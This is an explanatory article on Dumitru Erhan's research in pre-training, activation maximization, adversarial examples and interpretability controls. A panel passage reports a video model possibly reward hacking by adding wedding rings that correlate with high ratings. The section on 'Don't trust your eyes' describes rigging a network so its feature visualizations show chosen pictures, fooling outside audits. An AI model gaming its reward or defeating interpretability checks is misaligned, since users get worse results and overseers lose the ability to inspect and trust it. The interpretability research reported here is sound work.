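# Dumitru Erhan's Work on Feature Visualization and Adversarial Examples

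## Erhan's career, the pre-training study and public statements on safety

Dumitru Erhan is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind who works on neural networks for images and video. He co-wrote a 2009 report that presented a new way to picture what a part of a neural network responds to, and the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples." He also co-wrote two later papers that test methods for explaining a network's outputs. Credit for each paper belongs to the whole team unless a source says who did what.

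### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a large calculation built from many small, similar steps. Each step is a unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. In the networks Erhan studied as a doctoral student the curve was the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

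activation = sigmoid(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

Units are arranged in layers, and the first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the last produces the answer, such as a probability for each of the ten digits. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called deep.

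In supervised training, a programmer starts with small random weights and gives the network labelled examples, such as images of digits paired with the correct digit. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change with a slight change in each weight, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over many examples, one or a few at a time, is called stochastic gradient descent.

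The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. Descent ends in a valley, and the starting points that lead to that valley are its basin of attraction. A low valley means a low training error, the error on the examples used for training. The goal is a low test error, the error on new examples. A network that does well on the training examples but badly on new ones has overfitted. Regularization covers measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

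### From Chișinău to Google DeepMind

Erhan spent his early years in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova. In 2004 he completed his first degree at International University Bremen, where he studied electrical engineering and computer science, according to AI Engineer's profile *Dumitru Erhan*. He then did master's research on machine learning for drug discovery with the drug company AstraZeneca, followed by a doctorate in Montréal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. As a doctoral student, he described deep architectures as an "emerging field" in a note for VideoLectures' page *Dumitru Erhan*.

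In 2011 and 2012 Erhan worked at Yahoo Labs on ranking different kinds of results on a search page. At Google he built image-recognition models for Google Photos and co-authored the papers that introduced the image classifier GoogLeNet, the captioning model Show and Tell, and the object detector SSD. He later moved to video prediction at Google Brain, then the company's deep-learning research team. Google DeepMind lists him among the contributors to Veo 3, a model that generates video and sound together.

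The organisers of the AI Engineer World's Fair, a 2026 conference for software developers, introduced Erhan as a senior research director at Google DeepMind and co-lead of Gemini Omni, but Google Research's page *Dumitru Erhan* and a copy of his personal site still list him as part of Google Brain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a model that makes video from any combination of text, images, audio and video, and lets people edit the result through conversation.

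Five of Erhan's papers concern how to understand and test neural networks. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), written with Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, introduced activation maximization, which changes an input step by step to excite a chosen unit as strongly as possible. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), by the same four researchers with Pierre-Antoine Manzagol and Samy Bengio, investigated a training method whose success had not been fully explained. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the adversarial-examples paper, has Christian Szegedy as first author, followed by Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever, Joan Bruna, Erhan, Ian Goodfellow and Rob Fergus.

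The remaining two papers deal with saliency maps, images that show how important each pixel of an input supposedly is to the output. Erhan wrote *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017) with Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Sara Hooker, Julius Adebayo, Maximilian Alber, Kristof Schütt, Sven Dähne and Been Kim. Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim then proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a benchmark they first posted in 2018.

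The 2013 paper, *Intriguing properties*, has the most formal recognition. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave its first Test of Time award, for papers from its 2013 and 2014 editions. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* won, and *Intriguing properties* was runner-up (ICLR, 2024). The programme chairs credited *Intriguing properties* with helping to start research on attacks that fool neural networks and on defences against them.

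### Why did pre-training help?

Until the mid-2000s, networks with many hidden layers usually did worse than shallow ones. In 2006 several groups got around this with unsupervised pre-training. They trained the first hidden layer on the data without labels, so that it captured the main patterns in the inputs. They then froze that layer, trained the second on the first one's activations, and continued upward. Finally, they added an output layer and trained the whole network on labels, a stage known as fine-tuning.

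Pre-training worked well, but it was unclear why. Fine-tuning used the same loss and gradient descent as ordinary training and differed only in its starting weights. It was not obvious why the benefit of better starting weights should last through millions of later updates.

Erhan and colleagues considered three explanations for why pre-training helps. The first was that it merely gave the weights a more suitable size, in which case random weights of the same size would do as well. The second was that it helped optimization by starting the network near lower minima that a random start would miss, in which case pre-trained networks should reach a lower training error. The third was that it acted as a regularizer, confining the network to a region whose minima generalize better even if they are no lower. In that case, training error should stay the same or get worse while test error improves.

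Most of their experiments used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They pre-trained networks in two ways. In a stacked denoising auto-encoder, each layer learns to rebuild its input from a partly corrupted copy, for example one with some pixels set to zero. In a deep belief network, each layer is a small probabilistic model of the layer below. They trained each configuration from up to 400 random starts, where earlier comparisons had used one or a handful, so they could see how much of a result was due to chance.

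With pre-training, test error fell steadily as networks went from one hidden layer to four, but performance slipped at five. Without it, error rose after two layers, results varied much more with the random starting weights, and five-layer networks failed to train at all.

To test the weight-size explanation, the team pre-trained a network, recorded the distribution of weights in each layer, and drew fresh random weights from those distributions. The new weights had the right sizes but none of the coordination between them. The test errors on MNIST, in per cent, were as follows (mean and standard deviation across random starts):

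| Starting weights | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.81 ± 0.07 | 1.77 ± 0.10 |
| Random weights with pre-trained sizes | 1.94 ± 0.09 | 1.69 ± 0.11 |
| Pre-trained weights | 1.41 ± 0.07 | 1.37 ± 0.09 |

Matching the sizes of the pre-trained weights gave slightly worse results with one layer and slightly better results with two, but neither came close to the results of actual pre-training. The benefit of pre-training therefore comes from how the weights relate to one another.

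To test whether pre-training helps optimization or acts as a regularizer, the team plotted test loss against training loss throughout training for 400 pre-trained networks and 400 without pre-training. With a single hidden layer, the pre-trained networks reached a lower training loss, as the optimization account predicts, but this was not generally true with two or three layers. At any given training loss, however, the pre-trained networks had a lower test loss, which is how a regularizer behaves.

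The effect of layer size also suggested that pre-training acts as a regularizer. A regularizer restricts a network, so it should help large networks, which have capacity to spare, and harm small ones. When the team varied the size of the hidden layers from 25 to 800 units, pre-training improved the large networks and harmed the small ones, which is hard to explain if pre-training only aids optimization.

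In 2007, by contrast, Bengio and others had found that pre-training lowered training error when they limited the top layer to 20 units to keep it from memorizing the training set. But they had used early stopping, which ends training before the loss has settled and is itself a form of regularization. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without early stopping, the pre-trained networks ended with higher training error but lower test error. On MNIST, the standard regularizers, which penalize large weights, helped far less than pre-training did.

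### The trouble with very large data sets

An ordinary regularizer becomes less useful as the amount of data grows, because a network that never sees the same example twice has little chance to overfit. The team therefore tested pre-training on InfiniteMNIST, which produces a practically endless supply of digits by randomly distorting the originals. The pre-trained networks received 2.5 million updates without labels and 7.5 million with labels, while the other networks received 10 million with labels.

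The advantage of pre-training did not shrink in this setting, even though the best weight penalty was zero, as theory would suggest. In one comparison of single-layer networks, the pre-trained network also had lower training error, which is evidence for the optimization explanation that the MNIST experiments had seemed to refute.

Erhan and colleagues reconciled the two sets of findings with a hypothesis about the course of training. Weights tend to grow over time. In a network of sigmoid units, larger weights make the function more strongly curved and the loss landscape more rugged, so a step that could have moved the network into a neighbouring basin early on can no longer do so later. The first updates therefore determine which basin the network ends in. Pre-training uses those first updates to learn the structure of the inputs. Like a regularizer, it restricts where the network can go,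 but this restriction does not weaken as the amount of training data grows.

They also put this in mathematical form. Divide the space of possible weights into basins R₁, R₂ and so on, where basin Rₖ has volume vₖ. Let rₖ be the probability that a random start lands in Rₖ, and πₖ the probability that pre-training does. Starting from pre-trained weights then resembles a prior belief about the weights θ, with density

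P(θ) = πₖ / vₖ for θ in Rₖ,

where a random start would have rₖ / vₖ. The corresponding penalty is −log P(θ), which is heavy for any basin that pre-training almost never reaches. Inside a basin the penalty is constant and exerts no pull, so its entire effect comes from the choice of starting point. Nobody can calculate πₖ or vₖ for a real network, and the team offered the formula only as an illustration.

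Some of the evidence for the hypothesis is visual. The team represented each network by its outputs on the whole test set and plotted 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without on a plane as they trained. The pre-trained networks stayed in a separate, much smaller region. After about seven passes through the data, the paths of individual networks diverged and did not rejoin. Activation maximization also showed a difference between the two groups. In the pre-trained networks, units in the second and third layers responded to parts of digits and to whole digits, while the images from networks without pre-training were hard to interpret. Fine-tuning barely changed how the first layer looked.

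To test the hypothesis more directly, the team replaced one tenth of a stream of 10 million training examples at a time with fresh samples and measured how much the finished network's outputs changed. Early examples had more influence than most later ones, as the hypothesis requires, and pre-training reduced the influence of those early examples. The very last examples also had a large influence, but only because the size of the updates never decreased. In another experiment, the team pre-trained only some of the layers in three-layer networks. Networks with more pre-trained layers generalized better, and on ordinary MNIST they also had higher final training error.

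The regularization finding is solid for small data sets because it rests on hundreds of runs and several independent predictions. The large-data result is weaker because it comes from distorted versions of the same digits and a single random seed. The team acknowledged that other data might lead to other conclusions. Results already looked different for the deep auto-encoder that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer, where pre-training greatly reduces training error as well. The team concluded that the label "regularizer" only partly fits pre-training and that better optimization should matter a good deal with very large training sets, although people often summarize the study as showing that pre-training is a regularizer. A shorter conference paper by Erhan, Courville and colleagues (2010) has the same title and is easily confused with the journal study.

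### Pre-training then and now

Researchers in supervised vision soon stopped relying on unsupervised pre-training. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported that networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, could reach their best performance on large labelled data sets without it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition in classifying photographs with a deep network that they trained from random weights, using only labelled data. They wrote that they had left pre-training out for simplicity and expected that it would help. Few researchers tested this, because labelled images, graphics processors and newer regularizers already gave them what they needed. The switch from sigmoid to rectified linear units may also have weakened the effect of pre-training, since the 2010 hypothesis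 depends on how sigmoid units behave when their weights grow.

The word "pre-training" now has a different meaning. Developers of today's large models train all the layers together, usually to predict the next piece of a text, on enormous datasets not tied to any particular task. In the MNIST experiments, the unlabelled data were the same 60,000 images later used with labels, and the purpose was to make a digit classifier slightly better. Pre-training now provides most of what a model can do. Shane Gu, who works on Gemini at Google DeepMind, said in AI Engineer's *SOTA Generative Media Panel* (2026), in which Erhan also took part, that large-scale pre-training supplies much of a model's intelligence and that drawing out abilities afterwards through reinforcement learning can be expensive.

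### Statements on AI safety

Erhan appears to have made no public statement about catastrophic risk from AI, alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) or how governments should regulate AI. A signature on an open letter or a passing remark in an interview could have been missed. His papers and choice of employer don't show what he thinks about these questions.

Erhan's nearest relevant remark, from the same 2026 panel, was about evaluating video models. He described an experiment in which the team wrote descriptions of real videos, had Gemini Omni generate new videos from those descriptions, and asked people to compare the two. People largely preferred the generated videos, but he did not present this as a good result. He said the generated videos were sharper, with stronger contrast and more flattering skin tones, but were no more realistic and did not necessarily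 solve the user's problem. He concluded that human preferences are not a particularly "reliable barometer" of what developers should optimize for. He did not give the number of comparisons or the size of the margin. The transcript does not name its speakers, so the attribution to Erhan relies on AI Engineer's summary.

Later in the discussion, Nicole Brichtova, the third panellist from Google DeepMind, recalled a user noticing that the model tended to put wedding rings on the hands it generated. Gu suggested that the cause might be reward hacking, meaning that the model had picked up a feature that happened to go with high ratings. The panel did not establish the cause.

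## Activation maximization and the feature visualization that followed

A unit in the first hidden layer of an image network has one weight for each pixel, so arranging those weights in the shape of the image shows the pattern, or filter, that the unit responds to. The filters often look like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits and like edges in networks trained on natural images. This method doesn't work for second-layer units because their weights apply to the activations of other units, which have no position in the image.

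One way to interpret a deeper unit is to search a data set for the images that activate it most. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described several drawbacks of this method. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, and perhaps only part of each image causes the high activation. The team instead constructed such an image from scratch.

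### How activation maximization works

Activation maximization leaves the trained weights alone and adjusts the input:

x* = the input x, among all those with ‖x‖ = ρ, for which h(x) is largest

Here h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without a fixed norm, the search could often raise the activation just by scaling up the pixel values. The team measured h before the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid always rises with its input, the same image maximizes the activation before and after it.

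The search begins with random noise. A program computes the gradient of the activation h with respect to the pixels, moves the image a small step along it, and rescales the image to norm ρ, which the team set to the average norm of the images in the data set. The program repeats these steps until h almost stops rising.

A unit with two inputs, weights 3 and 4, and no bias computes h(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Suppose the input must have norm 1 and the search starts from (1, 0), where the activation is 3. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Adding one tenth of it gives (1.3, 0.4), which rescales to about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next step raises the activation to 4.56. The search converges to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This point is the weight vector (3, 4) divided by its length, so for a first-layer unit the method recovers the familiar filter. For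 a deeper unit, the gradient changes from one image to the next, and the search may stop at a local peak, where no small change to the image increases the activation even though a better image exists elsewhere.

The idea of finding the input of a fixed norm that most excites a unit predates the 2009 report. Neurophysiologists commonly describe a neuron by the stimulus that excites it most, and Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, computed such stimuli for units of the form ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c. They too usually set the norm to the average norm of the inputs. Their algorithm finds the true maximum, but only for quadratic units. The 2009 report, which does not cite them, offered a method for any network with a computable gradient. Berkes and Wiskott also warned, as later critics would, that the best stimulus can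 be an atypical, artificial input that pushes the unit into a state it rarely enters.

### The 2009 experiments

The team tested the method on deep belief networks and stacked denoising auto-encoders, the two types of network from the pre-training study. Each network had three hidden layers. One data set contained 2.5 million distorted digits, each 28×28 pixels, and the other contained 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12×12 pixels. The digit networks were trained without labels.

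The team ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, and most of them led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. This surprised the researchers, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many peaks. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the units tended to have one dominant pattern.

They also checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit by feeding the pattern into the network and recording the activations of the other units. After they corrected for units that respond to almost everything, the patterns mostly excited their own units far more than the others.

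Third-layer units in the digit networks produced shapes resembling digits, and some units in the natural-image networks responded to corners. The first-layer filters in one deep belief network looked so poor that an observer might have dismissed the whole model, but its second and third layers had learned more structured features.

The report compared activation maximization with two other techniques. In the first, also new, the researchers fixed a unit of a deep belief network at 1 and had the network generate inputs consistent with that setting. These samples looked like whole digits, while activation maximization tended to produce parts of digits. The parts may describe the single unit better, because many other units help shape a sample. The sampling technique also works only on networks that can generate data, which excludes many kinds.

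The other technique came from Honglak Lee and colleagues, who drew a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of the first-layer filters with the strongest connections to it. It is quick, but it ignores the weaker connections and the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. Erhan and colleagues kept 100 filters per unit and found that the sums showed only parts of the patterns that activation maximization found, and showed them less sharply. The two methods are related because, as long as the first-layer units are not near the flat ends of the sigmoid, the gradient for a second-layer unit points roughly towards the same weighted sum.

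The team judged "sharper" and "more interesting" by eye, and acknowledged that it had no objective measure for ranking the three methods. It also reported a failure on 20×20-pixel patches of natural images, where different starting points no longer converged on a single pattern. The researchers suspected that the method had worked so well before because digits and tiny patches are simple. They hoped that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, would make larger inputs manageable.

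Even a reliably found maximum doesn't show how far an input can vary before the unit stops responding. Quoc Le and others studied this in the Stanford paper *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*. Starting from the image that activated a unit most, they looked for the changes that lowered its activation least. One edge-detecting unit tolerated small shifts, rotations and changes of size, which the best image alone would not have revealed.

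### Why large networks gave noise

Convolutional networks made large inputs possible. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximization to one that sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Because the network had learned from labels, they knew which output unit represented which class. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty, maximizing S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the class score of image I and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used the raw score rather than the class's probability because the probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall, even if the image looks no more like the chosen class.

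The results were barely recognizable. Without a constraint of this kind, the search on a large network usually produces an image that looks like television static but activates the unit very strongly. A colour image of 227×227 pixels has more than 150,000 values, and hardly any combination of them looks like a photograph. Training on photographs does little to keep the network from responding strongly to the other combinations. The patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which come from the same kind of gradient search when the aim is to cause an error.

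That explains why the images look unnatural, but not why fine-grained patterns dominate them. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively suggested a reason. In networks they examined, the five first-layer edge filters that detect the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five that detect the finest had an average of 5.4. A second-layer unit may need larger weights on the fine filters to make use of both. The gradient passes back through those same weights, so it favours fine detail. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert later pointed to another cause. Layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones imprint a checkerboard pattern on the gradient. They added that nobody fully understood the effect.

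### Making the images legible

Between gradient steps, Yosinski and colleagues cleaned up the image slightly by shrinking all pixel values, blurring the image, and setting to zero the pixels that were faint or contributed little to the activation. Each measure helped, and combining them helped more. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by looking at the results. Their images and software also showed that one unit responded to human and animal faces, although none of the 1,000 classes was "face".

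Even so, these images often showed fragments of an object scattered across the frame. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) therefore used a second network that turns a short code into a realistic picture. They searched for the code whose picture most strongly activated the chosen unit, rather than adjusting pixels directly. The results looked almost like photographs.

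That realism might have come mostly from the picture generator rather than the unit. To test this, the team trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. One classifier's altered photographs had their quarters shuffled, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. With the same generator, units for the altered classes produced cut-up, oddly coloured or washed-out pictures, so the generator was not simply making everything look like an ordinary photograph. But the pictures got worse the more the classifier's design differed from the one used to build the generator.

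In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged all these methods along a spectrum. At one end is unconstrained optimization, which produces adversarial examples. At the other is a search through real images, which show what excites the unit together with the things that usually accompany it. They placed the 2009 report near the unconstrained end. They also warned that when a method uses a learned generator, it may be unclear which parts of the result came from the network under study.

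Their own method needed no generator. Before each step, they shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at random, so that only patterns that survived small movements could build up. They also represented the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusted the waves instead of the pixels. They scaled the waves to equal energy to keep fine detail from developing faster than broad shapes. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, the resulting images progressed from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

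Olah and colleagues also generated several images per unit, optimizing them to differ from one another. For one unit, the ordinary method had produced an image of the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Real photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. The researchers took such cases as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to study, a possibility that the 2013 adversarial-examples paper had also raised. They did not expect feature visualization to give a satisfactory understanding by itself.

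### Do the images help people?

These advances were all in how the images looked. Yosinski's and Nguyen's teams both chose their settings by eye. As in 2009, there was still no objective measure, until a group based mostly in Tübingen devised an experiment to provide one.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for one feature map (all the units that apply the same filter at different places) in GoogLeNet. Some references were synthetic images made with the 2017 method, and others were ordinary photographs that excited the feature map strongly or barely at all. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would excite it more. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

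In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and, when right, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 72 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 91 per cent with photographs when they saw nine strongly exciting and nine weakly exciting references. With one reference image, the figures were 65 and 73 per cent. Experts did no better than lay people, and picking feature maps that Olah and colleagues had found easy to interpret made no significant difference.

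The synthetic images are therefore informative, but less so than a few well-chosen photographs. A fair objection is that photographs have an advantage when the test also uses photographs. The researchers answered that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. The test also covered only one visualization method, and it was easy because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the feature map's range.

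Synthetic images should help more when the task is to find the cause of an activation, because they are supposed to leave out whatever merely accompanies it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), a follow-up led by Zimmermann, tested this by asking people how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation. They were right 68 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 60 per cent with no visualization. Simpler aids, such as photographs that strongly activate the unit, helped about as much as the synthetic images.

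### Can the images mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualization has to reflect what a unit does. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that distinguished photographs from the synthetic images generated during visualization. The altered units responded to photographs as before, but visualizing them produced whatever picture the researchers had chosen, including the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They used another technique to make all 512 units in one layer of a different network yield nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

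An attacker needs control of the model to do this, so it matters mainly for audits in which an outsider inspects a system that someone else built. For ordinary networks, the team devised a separate check. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how a network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as real cat photographs do. The team scaled similarity so that 1 is the match between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the match between photographs of different classes. Synthetic images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

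This is the more troubling result for everyday use, though it concerns one method and the output units of one network. Some mismatch in early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat doesn't need the fine texture of a photograph. A mismatch in the middle layers is harder to excuse, because units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

The team also proved a limit on how well a unit's activation for a new input can be predicted from the inputs that give its highest and lowest activations. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only these extremes can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing halfway between the highest and lowest activations. For example, consider a unit with a single input between 0 and 1 whose activation climbs from 0 to 1. The activation might stay near 0 until the very end, or it might jump almost to 1 at the start. The extremes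 are the same in both cases, but the activation at the midpoint is almost 0 in the first and almost 1 in the second. Better guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

A worst-case proof does not show that trained networks behave this way, and people in Borowski's experiments predicted activations well above chance. But the proof does mean that confidence in the pictures has to come from other evidence about the network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommended using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as real examples. Several researchers worked on all three of these critical studies, so the case against the method comes from a fairly small group.

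### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use activation maximization, but often on something other than a single unit. A common target is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that describes a layer's activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes such features by penalizing large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and by randomly transforming the image. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies the method to sparse-autoencoder features for pictures of patients' nerve cells. Other work covers tissue samples, in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), and bacterial colony counting (2026).

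Noise is still a problem in recent work. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualized directions that stand for concepts such as "car" or "building", found that the plain search often still gave fine-grained artifacts, and used the 2017 method instead. A newer remedy, which appears in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), fixes the strength of every wave in the image and lets the search change only how the waves line up. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects more broadly that hand-made restraints can bring in biases from outside the network. It proposes replacing them with EnergyDPS, which is based on an analysis of how the images are distributed. More natural images could narrow the gap that Geirhos and colleagues measured inside GoogLeNet, but their theorem applies to any method that reports only a unit's extremes,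 however realistic the images are.

For language models, researchers more often use real examples. Text consists of separate words and word fragments, so a search cannot change it gradually as it can a pixel. A common approach, described in *Circuit Insights* (2025), is to collect the passages that activate a feature most and write a description from them.

Work on images is also combining real examples with other evidence. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has a model write a one-sentence description of a feature, based on photographs that activate it strongly and weakly, maps of where it is active, and reconstructions of an image with the feature turned down and up. The test of that description is to pick which of two images activates the feature more, much like the task Borowski's participants faced.

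## Three tests of whether an interpretation means anything

An image or heat map can look meaningful for reasons that have little to do with the network. Researchers can check for this by adding a control, in which they repeat the procedure on something that should give a meaningless or unchanged result. Erhan co-wrote three papers that rely on such controls.

### Single units against random directions

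Researchers who look for the images that most strongly activate a unit assume that it makes sense to study units individually. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) before they turned to adversarial examples.

Write φ(x) for the list of activations that an image x produces in one layer. To pick out unit i, multiply this list, number by number, with a list eᵢ that has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else, and add up the products. With angle brackets for this operation, the image that excites the unit most is

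x′ = the image x in I for which ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ is largest

where I is a set of real images that the network did not see in training. The team then swapped eᵢ for a list of random numbers, v:

x′ = the image x in I for which ⟨φ(x), v⟩ is largest

The list v is a direction, a weighted combination of all the units in the layer. If three units have activations (5, 0, 10), the first unit scores 5, while the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11.

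The team first tried this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, collecting the highest-scoring test images for each unit and each random direction. One unit's top images were digits with a diagonal straight stroke. The images for random directions looked just as coherent, and one set showed digits with a loop at the lower left. The same thing happened with photographs in AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The researchers concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

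The evidence came from researchers looking at rows of images and writing captions for them, without a score or independent raters. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), pointed out that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. In one psychology experiment, participants found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. Shalizi asked how much meaning people would read into an equally large set of images picked at random, a control that the paper lacked.

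In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the captions with a score. They gathered images in which people had marked the locations of more than a thousand concepts, from colours to objects. They then found the regions where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. The score is the area where the two sets of regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. A unit that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for that concept, and a layer's result was the number of different concepts its units detected.

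They then randomly rotated the 256 units of a late AlexNet layer, replacing each unit with a random direction. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and produce the same outputs. Yet the number of detected concepts fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. The longer study *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on two other data sets and found a significant drop in both.

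This refutes the claim that units are no better than random directions, at least for these networks and this list of concepts. It does not refute the other half of the 2013 conclusion, since the rotation preserves all the information the network needs. The detector test is also stricter than the 2013 test, because a unit has to match a concept across the whole data set. Similar images produce similar activations and so get similar scores in any direction, which may be enough to make a handful of top images look alike.

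Later work on language models gives evidence both for and against interpreting single units. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that individual units predicted features of a text better than random combinations did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes a more recent case for single units. But *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes units in the language model BERT whose top sentences shared a clear theme in one data set and a different theme in another. One unit seemed to deal with the meanings of song titles, but when the researchers ran 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering set, the unit's top sentences did not fit that theme.

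### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Superposition could explain why units are partly meaningful but seldom cleanly so. The hypothesis is that a layer with n units stores many more than n features by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The activations are then a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is now the list of activations, each f is a feature's direction, each a is the strength of that feature, and m is much larger than n. The scheme works only if nearly all the strengths are zero at any one time.

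A layer of two units can represent three features using directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A rectified linear unit turns the negative values into 0, leaving only the first feature's reading. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Overlap therefore causes little error when features are rare but a lot when they are common.

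In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that arranged their features in such triangles, as well as in pentagons and tetrahedra. They also described an opposing pressure in layers with a "privileged basis", where something about the design encourages features to line up with units. Together, the two pressures would produce the mixed picture that Bau and colleagues measured, though Elhage's team said it was very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks. Gurnee and colleagues argued informally for superposition by noting that GPT-3, which has 5 million units, probably stores information about more people than that.

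If features are overlapping directions, the task is to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two steps. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, often 32 times as long or more, and a decoder rebuilds x from z as a weighted sum of learned directions. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry is a candidate feature, or latent. Researchers usually have a language model label each latent from its top passages, then score the label by how well a model can use it to predict where else the latent is active.

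In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure with a control much like the random directions of 2013. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies that had learned nothing about language because their weights had been replaced with random numbers. At the largest size, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained model. When the team fed in fresh noise for every word, the scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring itself was not broken. At the smallest sizes, the labels for the random copies scored noticeably worse than those for the trained models.

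A likely reason is that text has sparse structure of its own, which a random network preserves. The latents from random copies tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, in both early and late layers. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as abstract features would. Heap and colleagues therefore concluded only that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something in a trained model, not that they find nothing there.

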